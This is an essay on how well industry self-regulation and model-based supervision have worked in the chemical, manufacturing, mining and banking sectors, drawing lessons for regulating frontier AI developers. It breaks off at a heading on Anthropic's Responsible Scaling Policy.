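In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The large companies could not repair their reputations alone, so in 1989 their trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. It had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that these set standards for how companies were managed, not for how much they polluted. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify an amount, so in principle a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

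Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. A board member described the association's approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but it had never done so for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because the federal inventory includes chemicals as different in toxicity as chlorine gas and methanol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, whereas the usual worry is that volunteers are companies that already perform well.

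Members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each firm with itself over time, and found no statistically significant difference. That test had limited data because it relied on firms that joined or left, and membership changed slowly, from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. They therefore had some confidence that the programme had not helped its members improve, but much less that it had slowed their improvement.

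Another comparison was between the yearly rates at which companies cut their emissions before 1990 and from 1990 on. The rate rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 for members. The industry as a whole halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the decade, so a member could have published an accurate graph of its falling emissions and credited Responsible Care, even though companies outside the programme had sped up their cuts more.

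King and Lenox discuss weaknesses in their study. Members may have reported their early emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The programme may also have prevented accidents or improved transport safety, neither of which shows up in emissions data. Their explanation is still plausible. A shared label makes it harder for outsiders to tell bad companies from good ones, so a bad company can join for protection.

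King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies also ran and which Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The institute had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who can investigate a company and have no stake in the result.

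By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had contributed directly to the reform.

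### Twenty-five days a year

ISO 14001 plants usually have outside auditors, whereas Responsible Care at first had none. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. For each facility, they counted the months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed it as out of compliance. Regulators usually assign that status only after a warning and several further steps.

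The study estimated that certification reduced the time a plant spent out of compliance by about 7% of the year, or 25 days. The simple difference was only about four days a year, with certified plants out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. The rest of the estimated effect comes from the correction for selection. If certification really cut the figure by more than seven points, the certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without it, so they must have been worse than average in ways the data did not directly record.

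Plants with a middling record were the most likely to join, and plants that always or never complied were the least likely. Frequent inspections also made joining more likely. Correcting for these differences requires something that affects whether a plant joins but does not otherwise affect whether it complies. Potoski and Prakash used the amount a plant emits, arguing that clean air rules mostly dictate equipment and paperwork rather than the quantity of pollution. Large emissions could still affect compliance if they mean a plant has more equipment to break down, but Potoski and Prakash answered that the result did not depend on this choice. Without the emissions measure, the correction relies on an assumption about the shape of a statistical distribution, which is hard to check. Other statistical models also favoured the certified plants, so the direction of the effect is more believable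 than the 25-day estimate.

A facility can also comply with the law and still pollute. *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), another paper by Potoski and Prakash, studied emissions at more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones, even after controlling for each facility's past emissions and compliance. Potoski and Prakash thought the outside audits stopped plants from shirking, while the management system helped those that broke the law out of ignorance. They had no direct evidence for this, though regulators and managers repeatedly told them that the audits helped.

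Aravind and Christmann (2011) give reason to doubt that audits catch poor implementation. They found that certified plants overall did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Plants that had implemented the standard well did better, but those that had implemented it badly did not, although both groups had the same certificate. Auditors had passed plants whose certification was decoupled from their practices. Plants normally choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason not to look too closely, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat later confirmed.

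The study doesn't show whether good implementation causes better performance. A manager who cares about pollution will probably implement the standard properly, and would also have cut emissions without it. Coglianese and Nash describe a Harvard conference where one participant called the management system "an epiphenomenon", a by-product of whatever already motivated the company. Robert Kagan's research on paper mills in four countries gives this view some support. He found that mills did better where managers were committed to the environment and systematic about it.

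### The same system at different mines

A company's head office can be committed to a system that its own sites ignore. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied worker safety at two Australian mining companies, each with several sites. The first company used the same safety systems and standards at all its mines, but staff at different mines interpreted and applied them differently. Gunningham and Sinclair attributed much of the variation in safety to how far workers and managers trusted each other. Comparing these mines avoids part of the selection problem because they shared an owner and a system, but other differences between the mines could still explain some of the variation.

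The second company had let its mines run themselves and was struggling to bring them under central control. A legal duty to have a management system did not change behaviour at sites where the workplace culture was hostile to it. Staff could comply formally without changing how they worked. Resentment at such sites sometimes dates from old industrial disputes, which a new company manual is unlikely to resolve.

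Gunningham and Sinclair use the example of a guardrail to explain why trust matters more under this sort of law. If a rule fixes the height of a guardrail, an inspector can measure it even if nobody at the mine is trustworthy. A duty to assess risks leaves room for interpretation, and the assessment depends heavily on what miners are willing to tell the assessor. A miner who expects to be blamed for a near miss may not report it. The company's records then show fewer near misses, and head office may take this as a sign that safety has improved.

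### When planning was compulsory

The state planning laws provide the best evidence that making companies plan can reduce harm. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those in the 14 states with such laws to those elsewhere. Plants that had to plan were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, and they cut their toxic releases more. Coglianese and Nash report the difference as nearly 60,000 pounds of toxic chemicals.

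Plants could not opt out of their state's law, so the result does not depend on which managers wanted to take part. But states chose whether to pass the law, and a state whose voters cared about pollution may also have put pressure on its factories in other ways at the time. Bennear used repeated observations of each plant, which controls for lasting differences between states but not for new pressures that arrived at the same time as the law.

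*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* looked at state pollution-prevention programmes more broadly and also found reductions. It estimates that releases fell by about 12% overall, by 24% in the states that acted early and by only 5% in those that acted late. Early states may have had better programmes, or more waste that was easy to cut. The factories report the data themselves, and the study notes that closer monitoring could make reported releases go up or down, depending on whether regulators can check the reports. Some of the measured improvement may therefore be a change in reporting.

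These laws worked without telling companies how much to cut. That fits Coglianese and Lazer's model, in which a firm sometimes needs a push only to plan and then acts out of self-interest. A factory might reduce its solvent losses, for example, once it knows how much they cost. The model also suggests that the gains should shrink once a plant has found its cheap improvements, and the effect that Bennear measured seems to have faded after about six years. Some participants at the Harvard conference had instead expected the gains to grow over time, because they thought information from a management system would take years to reach product designers and would matter most when the company next built a production line.

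Pressure from a customer produced weaker results. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities and compared those that had adopted a system because a customer demanded it with those that had neither a system nor such a demand. The first group reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, spills and leaks, but not in other areas. Even these improvements may be overstated, since managers were describing their own plants.

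Coglianese and Nash concluded that such strategies deserve more use but should not be the main method of environmental protection. Many people at the conference believed that the largest improvements require expensive new equipment or a different business strategy, and doubted that requiring a company to plan would lead it to pay for either. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese described the gains from flexible rules as marginal and sometimes only potential.

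### Performance Track

The EPA went further with its National Environmental Performance Track, launched in June 2000, which offered companies lighter regulation in return for good management. To join, a facility had to have met its legal requirements, have an environmental management system in place, and set goals for further improvement. According to *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, programmes of this kind offered fewer inspections, quicker permits, lower penalties, more choice over how to meet standards, and public praise. The agency aimed to identify and reward strong performers so that the weak would improve to earn the same rewards.

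This required the agency to know which facilities were strong. The EPA called Performance Track its flagship voluntary programme and described its members, who eventually numbered in the hundreds, as top performers. It closed the programme in 2009, early in the Obama administration. In *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014), Coglianese and Nash found no good evidence that members generally outperformed similar facilities outside the programme. Members differed in their greater readiness to deal with government and community groups and to seek recognition.

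The application process may have made this likely. A plant with low emissions might stay out because its manager disliked paperwork, while an average plant with a good public relations office applied. The rewards also had drawbacks. Public praise was easy for the EPA to give, but it attracted companies that wanted praise. Fewer inspections were worth more to companies, but they meant the agency would see less of plants whose environmental performance it had not established.

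### Ignored, distorted or captured

Responsible Care is the clearest case of companies ignoring a scheme. Its members filed their reports for years but, judging by their emissions, would have done about as well without it. The badly run certified plants and the resistant mines also ignored their schemes. Companies did not ignore the state planning laws, at least in their early years. Enforcement also made a difference on the Charles River in Boston, where the EPA announced a goal for cleaner water. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson found that the inspections and penalties that followed played a major role in the improvement.

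There is less evidence that the systems damaged environmental work, partly because few researchers looked for it. Managers of three certified plants told Potoski and Prakash that the paperwork was substantial, but that does not show that anyone became worse at finding pollution. Fear of the law is a more likely source of damage, since a company may avoid an audit that could uncover punishable violations. About 25 states gave companies some legal protection for what their audits found. Plants in those states had worse compliance records, though Potoski and Prakash warn that poor compliance may have led states to pass the laws, rather than the laws causing poor compliance.

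Mine safety in New South Wales shows the difficulty for regulators. In *Regulation and the role of trust*, Gunningham and Sinclair describe an inspectorate that traditionally advised and persuaded mining companies, until politicians pushed it towards tough prosecution after a mining disaster. Gunningham and Sinclair concluded that persuasion could lead to regulatory capture and that tough prosecution could be equally counterproductive. Inspectors and mining companies deal with each other frequently, and a mine manager who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to volunteer less information.

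Capture is harder to judge, because ISO 14001 and Responsible Care were never laws. Multinational companies had a large part in writing ISO 14001, and chemical companies wrote all of Responsible Care. That becomes a form of capture when officials give such a standard legal weight, as American regulators had begun to do. A Wisconsin official called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" and said that few regulators would give a certified plant an automatic pass, but regulators did judge other management systems by whether they were equivalent to it. Performance Track came closer to capture, because a company's own system and goals helped it qualify for fewer inspections. The EPA could still reject an applicant, but it had publicly staked its reputation on the program's members being excellent, so it had little reason to look for evidence that they were ordinary.

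### Where an AI developer differs from a factory

Most of the statistical studies relied on numbers from outside the management system. A researcher could ignore what a chemical company wrote about its culture and look up how many pounds of arsenic it released. King and Lenox remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. This is true of frontier AI, because there is no comparable measure of how much a developer adds to the risk of an engineered pandemic, and the developer has a large influence on its own evaluation scores. Developers could usefully report some narrower numbers, such as how many unapproved copies of the weights exist or how many days it takes to fix a known weakness in a filter, but a company could do well on these while preparing for the wrong catastrophe.

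Rare disasters can sometimes be studied. Paul Kleindorfer analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities, a large enough sample to show that economic, regulatory and community factors all affected accident rates. There are too few frontier AI developers for that kind of comparison. If one of them delays a launch after a law passes, researchers won't have 3,000 similar companies to help them judge whether it would have delayed anyway. A regulator would have to rely on internal records and interviews, more like the mining study.

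Safety measures are also less likely to pay for themselves at an AI developer than at a factory. Deleting forgotten copies of the weights is cheap, but a six-week trial or a delayed launch costs money and mostly benefits other people. The state laws could rely on managers to act once they had a plan, but an AI law would more often need to require the company to carry out its plan.

Companies that adopted ISO 14001 were also subject to the Clean Air Act, with its required equipment, permits and inspectors. Potoski and Prakash explicitly did not claim that ISO 14001 would work if those rules were weaker. AI developers face far fewer fixed requirements beyond their own plans, so less protection remains if a plan turns out to be empty.

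The findings about trust probably apply well to frontier AI developers. A developer may have only a few offices, but the people who train, test and sell its models can differ from each other as much as the people at two different mines. An engineer who notices something odd at the end of a training run has to decide whether to report it, and will remember what happened to the last person who reported something. Federation Press' *Managing Mining Hazards*, which describes Gunningham and Sinclair's later book, says that audits, reporting and monitoring are fully effective only when trust and commitment support them. A law can require a reporting channel and protect the people who use it, but it cannot make employees believe that anyone will act on what they report.

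Of these schemes, the nuclear institute most resembles what a legislature might want for AI. The industry had few companies, expert peers and a regulator that could shut down a plant. But regulation had reduced competition between the companies, so a company could close a reactor for repairs without fearing that a rival would take its customers. AI developers fear losing customers to rivals, so they are unlikely to press one another to slow down unless the regulator can impose the same delay on all of them.

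## Bank capital rules: what happened when regulators relied on banks' own risk models

Banking regulators let a bank's own risk models determine how much capital the law required it to hold, whereas a factory with an ISO 14001 certificate still had to meet the same Clean Air Act requirements.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and that it never has to repay. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital can lose $8 billion before it owes more than it owns. Regulators set a minimum because shareholders often prefer less capital, as borrowed money raises their returns in good years. Depositors have little reason to object, since the government insures their deposits and may rescue a large bank.

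### Why regulators let banks do the calculation

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the richest countries, writes capital standards that national authorities then put into law. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few categories and gave each a fixed weight, so a loan to a solid company needed as much capital as a loan to a shaky one. Critics soon pointed out that a bank could earn more on the same capital by picking the riskier borrowers within a category (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*).

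In 1993 the Committee proposed another fixed method, for losses on trading. Large banks already had computer models of their trading risks and asked to use those instead. The Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) allowed this on certain conditions. A bank's model could account for positions that offset each other. For example, if a bank owns shares in an airline and an oil producer, a jump in the oil price hurts the airline and helps the producer, but a simple fixed charge treats the two holdings as separate risks.

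The Committee also wanted to reward banks for measuring risk well. In a press release that December, the Basle Committee (1996) reported that banks' own models would generally produce a lower capital requirement than the standard method, which it thought would encourage banks to build sound models. The prospect of a lower requirement also gave banks a reason to prefer models that set it low.

### Value-at-risk and the 1996 formula

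Value-at-risk is the amount that a portfolio's losses should rarely exceed over a given period. If a bank's ten-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $100 million, it expects to lose more than that in one ten-day period out of a hundred, but the figure does not indicate how much more. To calculate it, a bank might take its current holdings, work out what they would have gained or lost under past price movements, and find the loss that only 1% of the results exceed. If the data come from a year when prices moved little, the figure will be low, even if prices move much more the next year.

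The 1996 rules required banks to use the 99% level, a ten-day period and at least one year of data. The capital requirement for general market risk was

*capital = max(V, k × A)*

where *V* is the previous day's value-at-risk, *A* is the average over the last sixty business days, and *k* is a multiplier of at least 3. The previous day's figure matters only if it is more than *k* times the recent average, so in ordinary times the requirement is simply *k × A*.

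Some banks complained that a multiplier of 3 was too high for models as precise as theirs. The Basle Committee replied that markets produce extreme movements more often than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that past prices can be a poor guide to future ones, and that models based on end-of-day positions miss trading during the day. The multiplier was partly meant to cover errors that nobody could yet identify.

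It could also rise. In a procedure called backtesting, the bank compares each day's trading result with its one-day value-at-risk and counts an exception whenever the loss is larger. An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year. The table gives the schedule in the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model produces this many |
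|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 89.2% |
| 5 | 3.40 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 2.7% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.3% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | about 0.03% |

A bank with five to nine exceptions faces the increase unless it shows that its model is sound. With ten or more, the increase is meant to be automatic.

A year of data is too little to show whether a model is slightly wrong. A model that covers 98% of days instead of 99% will still produce four or fewer exceptions 44% of the time, and the bank will then face no penalty. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank that reports a risk figure about 12% too low has that same chance of avoiding a penalty that year.

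Large understatements of risk are easy to detect, but under the formula alone they still reduce the capital a bank needs. Suppose an accurate model would give a bank an average value-at-risk of $100 million, so that it would need 3 × 100 = $300 million of capital. If the bank reports $50 million instead, it needs 3 × 50 = $150 million. On the bell-curve assumption, it would then have about thirty exceptions a year, far more than the ten that raise the multiplier to its maximum of 4. It would then need 4 × 50 = $200 million, which is still $100 million less than if it had reported accurately.

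The highest multiplier is only a third larger than the lowest, so it cancels out an understatement of at most 25%. An understatement of that size would produce about ten exceptions, the point at which the multiplier reaches its maximum. The formula can't deter a bank from understating its risk further, so deterrence then depends on the supervisor. The Basle Committee expected supervisors to investigate a model with that many exceptions, make the bank improve it, and in severe cases forbid the bank to use it.

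### Did banks understate their trading risk?

Because banks had to forecast their losses every day, researchers could compare the forecasts with actual losses. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses value-at-risk figures and exceptions, which are days when losses exceeded the value-at-risk figure, from some of the largest American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. Each of its 497 observations covers one bank for one quarter. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the average was 0.54.

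That average combines very different periods. Banks had an average of 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. Their models were, if anything, too cautious in calm years but failed during the crisis. This may only mean that the crisis surprised everyone.

Begley and colleagues therefore tested whether exceptions depended on how badly a bank needed to save capital. A bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the quarter after its equity capital fell by one standard deviation, controlling for lasting differences between banks and market-wide shocks in each quarter. A bank short of capital may hold riskier assets, but that alone should not produce more exceptions, because an accurate model would account for the extra risk.

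A bank's model might still deteriorate for innocent reasons just as its capital falls. To test this, the researchers compared banks on either side of the line in the Basel schedule between four exceptions and five. A bank just below the line has a strong reason to avoid another exception, which would bring a higher multiplier and closer scrutiny. A bank just above it already faces much of that burden. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. The quality of models is unlikely to change so abruptly between four exceptions and five, although a fifth exception may also be an early sign that a model has started to fail.

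Banks can underreport risk without falsifying numbers. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied systematically with choices such as the simulation method and the amount of historical data used, and that banks with little equity tended to choose less conservative methods. A supervisor might find any one of these choices reasonable on its own.

### Estimating the same borrower's risk

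Basel II, the Committee's next agreement, let banks use their own models for ordinary loans as well. A bank estimated the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and the higher the estimate, the more capital it had to hold. Germany introduced the system in 2007. Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, only 45 applied to use their own models, but they included the largest banks and made about half the loans in the sample.

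Supervisors had considerable power over these models. They examined each one before the bank could use it to calculate its capital requirement, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. Because the examinations took time, banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others, although it made similar estimates for both.

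This allowed an unusually good comparison. A machinery company might borrow from two banks, one that has moved the loan to the new system and one that is still waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default in the same year, so their estimates should be similar. But the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%.

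Banks charged interest rates on loans under the new system that were at least as high as those on other loans. They would probably have charged less if they had believed these borrowers were safer. Banks that were short of capital also understated risk by more. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital requirement on these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

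The pattern appeared in every year up to 2012, both during the financial crisis, when defaults might have surprised any honest forecaster, and during the recovery. It also appeared when the researchers compared estimates for the same borrower in the same year, both of which a recession would affect. The problem was concentrated in loans that banks made after the reform, and the researchers found no significant drop in a bank's estimate when an existing loan moved to the new system. They concluded that the new incentives had made the models worse at predicting defaults, but did not accuse the banks of fraud. For instance, a loan officer who has heard that a borrower is about to lose its main customer has less reason to include that in the estimate once a higher estimate would require the bank to hold more capital.

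Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in American data on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Their data covered 14,870 credits and fifteen banks that reported their estimates to regulators between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital tended to report lower default probabilities than the other banks on the same loan. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted size, and so its capital requirement, by about a third.

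To test whether banks with little capital are simply run by optimists, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. The link between low capital and low risk estimates remained. It was strongest for loans to private companies, which outsiders know less about. Estimates from banks with little capital also explained loan interest rates less well, which suggests that they contained less real information.

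A supervisor could use the same comparison to find banks with unusually low estimates, but Plosser and Santos warn that a bank that expects this comparison may report what it thinks other lenders will report. The estimates would then agree with each other, and the supervisor would learn less about the borrower.

### JPMorgan's new model

These studies measure results from outside the banks, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) draws on the bank's internal records of its 2012 losses. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Traders in its London office ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The portfolio's face value grew from about $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion in the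 first quarter of 2012. The positions were so large that the press called one of the traders the "London Whale".

In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the office over its value-at-risk limit for four days, and pushed the whole bank over its limit. Analysts in the office thought the existing model overstated the risk. On 30 January, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the office switched to a new one. The new model halved the portfolio's value-at-risk, which ended the breach without the traders selling anything and gave them room to take more risk. The bank later found that the new model relied on error-prone manual data entry and had mistakes in its formulas. The bank went back to the old model on 10 May.

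JPMorgan should have obtained approval for the new model from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but did not. It did send the regulator routine notices that a new model would sharply reduce the figure. The regulator did not ask how JPMorgan's investment office had halved its risk overnight. The regulator also received regular reports as the investment office breached its limits and advisory levels more than 330 times in four months. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence that the regulator had reviewed those reports when they arrived.

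Another of JPMorgan's own measures gave a much better warning. In late February, it indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. The office's chief market risk officer wrote to a colleague that the numbers looked "like garbage". He later said he meant that they were unreliable. The portfolio later lost at least $6.2 billion. The close match was partly luck, because the measure described an extreme scenario and was not a prediction. But if the bank had taken it seriously in early March, it could have avoided the disastrous trades later that month.

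Instead, staff looked for ways to bring the number down. The office's head of quantitative analysis proposed dividing its positions between two capital calculations to produce the lowest total. A colleague phoned to advise him not to put such things in email. The bank eventually let him choose the initial division on that basis. He seems to have sincerely believed that the formulas were arbitrary and overstated the risk. This makes the episode more worrying for a regulator, because honest staff with strong opinions about their own portfolio may act much like dishonest staff.

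### The SEC's programme for investment banks

JPMorgan's American regulator had legal powers that it failed to use. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was in a weaker position when it began supervising large investment banks in 2004. These banks could apply to use their own models to calculate the capital of their brokerage businesses. In return, the parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. The SEC directly oversaw five groups, including Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers.

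Bear Stearns almost ran out of money in March 2008, even though it had met the SEC programme's capital and liquidity requirements, and JPMorgan bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) found that SEC staff had known that the firm's holdings of mortgage securities exceeded its internal limits, that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in those securities, and that it had been unable or unwilling to update its models as conditions changed. The staff did not make the firm reduce those holdings.

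Supervision was lax in other ways. The SEC admitted Bear Stearns to the programme before finishing its inspection, and let the banks' internal auditors do critical work that the rule had assigned to outside auditors. The programme set no limit on a bank's total borrowing relative to its capital. The previous rules had one, but brokers could choose a different test instead, so it is unclear how much difference dropping it made.

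The SEC Office of Inspector General did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, and wrote that its audit did not show that weak supervision was the cause. SEC chairman Christopher Cox had described Bear Stearns as a well-capitalised firm that suffered a sudden loss of confidence. But he thought the programme was badly designed because banks could leave it whenever they liked, and in September 2008 the SEC published his conclusion that "voluntary regulation does not work". If a supervisor demands too much under such a scheme, the bank may leave and no longer be subject to its demands. JPMorgan could not opt out of supervision, however, and its regulator still missed the warning signs, so compulsory supervision would not have been enough by itself.

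### Floors, limits and tests run by the supervisor

After the crisis, the Basel Committee still let banks use their own models but limited how much they could gain from them. Its main reform, agreed in 2017, is the output floor. A bank that uses its own models must also calculate its total risk-weighted assets by the standard method, and it cannot use a total below 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. The Committee had already set a similar floor in 1996, at 50% of the standard charge, for the risks specific to individual shares and bonds, because it doubted that banks' models captured them.

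The floor limits the damage from a bad model without requiring a supervisor to find the mistake. But it doesn't affect a bank whose models give $90 billion when they should give $100 billion, so smaller understatements still reduce the capital a bank must hold. Banks fairly object that the floor penalises those with genuinely safe loans. A bank already at the floor saves no capital by replacing a risky borrower with a safe one that has the same standard weight, the same incentive problem that led regulators to adopt models. How much this matters depends on how far one trusts the models, and the German results are a good reason to accept a somewhat crude rule.

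The Committee also restricted the models directly. For example, it set a minimum default probability of 0.05% for corporate borrowers and stopped banks from using their own models for holdings of shares. Behn and colleagues had found that banks understated risk most for borrowers with low estimated default probabilities, so a minimum there makes sense. But every restriction discards some information, including from banks that estimate risks honestly, and adds detail to rules that were already complicated. The same researchers support limits on banks' discretion and suggest that simpler, more transparent rules might work better.

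In stress tests, supervisors make their own estimates. The Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, estimates how much each large American bank would lose in it, and uses the result to set part of the bank's capital requirement. The bank cannot lower its requirement by changing its own model. But the Federal Reserve still needs data from the banks, and the imagined recession may not resemble the next real one. If banks all adjust their portfolios to do well in the same test, they may also develop the same weaknesses.

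Supervisors must decide how much of the test to reveal. Zhao (2023) models a bank that knows more about its own assets and a regulator that knows more about the economy. Disclosing the regulator's model can undermine the test's results, because the bank can respond to the model as well as to the risk. Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders cannot find the regulator's errors and a bank may face a higher capital requirement without knowing why. In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on them.

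A supervisor with so much discretion might also go easy on banks with influence. Thomas Schneider, Philip Strahan and Jun Yang studied the American stress tests and found that the large trading banks, which had the most obvious claim to be too big to fail, faced the toughest tests, and that political or regulatory connections made no detectable difference. This is good evidence against capture through favours, but weaker evidence against the broader kind that Teubner described, in which officials adopt the industry's assumptions about what could go wrong. If supervisors and banks all believe that house prices cannot fall nationwide, every bank will face the same inadequate test, whatever its connections.

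These repairs have been slow to reach the law. The European Union began phasing in the output floor in 2025, more than a decade after the financial crisis. The floor is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. The EU has postponed the new rules for trading risks until 2027, and Britain scheduled its own version of the 2017 agreement for January 2027. In the United States, regulators proposed in 2023 to stop using banks' own models for credit risk. Banks campaigned against the proposal, and the regulators did not adopt it.

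### What the rules did to banks' risk management

Banks responded to these rules by building models, hiring people to maintain them and submitting them for approval. The large German banks that adopted the new system also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. The SEC's programme is more likely to have changed little, because Bear Stearns met its requirements while carrying on with its mortgage business, though no one knows exactly what the firm would have done without the programme.

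The German evidence shows distortion more clearly than anything from the environmental schemes. The same banks estimated the same kind of risk less accurately when the estimate affected their capital requirements. Regulators had wanted to reward good measurement, but they made it worse for these loans. JPMorgan is an example of how distortion can occur inside a company, as skilled analysts there spent their time working out how to classify trades to get a lower number. Some of the investment in models may still have improved how banks managed risk elsewhere, but none of these studies measured whether it did.

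It is less clear whether the banks captured the rules. They asked to use their own models, got permission, and then supplied the numbers on which their capital requirements depended. But the formula remained public, and the Committee rejected their request for a lower multiplier. German supervisors also delayed approving models they considered unsatisfactory, but the bias remained in the models they approved. A typical large bank might have more than a hundred models with thousands of parameters, and no official could review every choice. Supervisors had the final say by law, but in practice they often accepted the bank's decisions.

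### Forecasts that cannot be checked against daily losses

An AI developer that estimates the risk of a catastrophe has an incentive to underestimate it, as a bank does, since a high estimate may mean expensive safeguards or a delayed launch. But a bank makes a forecast every trading day and learns the next day whether its losses exceeded it. After a year, a supervisor has 250 results and can usually spot a badly wrong model. Suppose a developer estimates a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model will help someone cause a catastrophe, and the true chance is one in 100. There is still a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, so a supervisor would probably not be able to tell from the developer's record that the estimate was wrong.

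Banks have a milder version of this problem. Backtesting checks a bank's risk model against losses that should occur on one day in a hundred, and reveals much less about the rare losses that destroy a bank. Before the financial crisis, banks looked safe because their losses rarely exceeded their models' estimates.

Some forecasts about AI can be checked quickly. A developer could predict how many dangerous requests in 10,000 will get past its filters, and an outside tester could then count them. If far more got through than predicted, the regulator could require more testing before the next release. The test would only measure how well the filters work against known methods of attack.

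The research on banks also suggests ways to detect bias without waiting for a catastrophe. The interest rates banks charged showed that they did not fully believe their own default estimates. A regulator could similarly compare a developer's safety evaluations with what it tells customers. A company that advertises a model as able to do weeks of a biologist's work should have to explain why its safety report finds the model of little use to a novice. Several teams could also evaluate the same model, as several banks rated the same borrower, provided the teams did not know each other's results in advance.

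AI developers could also make a change like JPMorgan's. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold may decide that the test was too sensitive and replace it, and the new test may well be better. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate any new risk model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to evaluations and require the developer to report the old and new tests' results together for a time.

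*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a closer copy of the Basel system for models that developers use internally. One of its measures multiplies the computing power used to train a model by a score for the model's autonomy and a score for its reach, meaning how many systems and users it can affect. Models with higher results would need stronger safeguards, such as more isolation from networks or more independent audits. A capable model in a sealed environment would otherwise score close to zero, so the proposal sets a minimum reach score, much like the floors in the banking rules.

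Someone has to choose the two scores, which run from 0 to 1. If a developer persuades the regulator that its model's reach is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the measured risk falls by half, just as the London portfolio's did. Mehta defends the measure by comparing it to banks' risk-weighted assets, which are also estimates but have been useful. However, supervisors could eventually compare banks' estimates with defaults, and they have no equivalent check on the reach of a model that has not yet caused harm. The proposal includes independent testing and gives more credit to testers with more access to the model, which should help.

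Another advantage of capital over AI safeguards is that it covers losses from any cause. A bank with an extra $10 billion of capital can absorb another $10 billion of losses, whether they come from mortgages, a rogue trader or something its models left out. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing to stop an AI model from helping someone attack a power grid. Regulators could also correct for unknown errors in banks' risk models by multiplying the models' results by three, but there is no simple equivalent for AI safety tests.

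## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: voluntary commitments before and after the law

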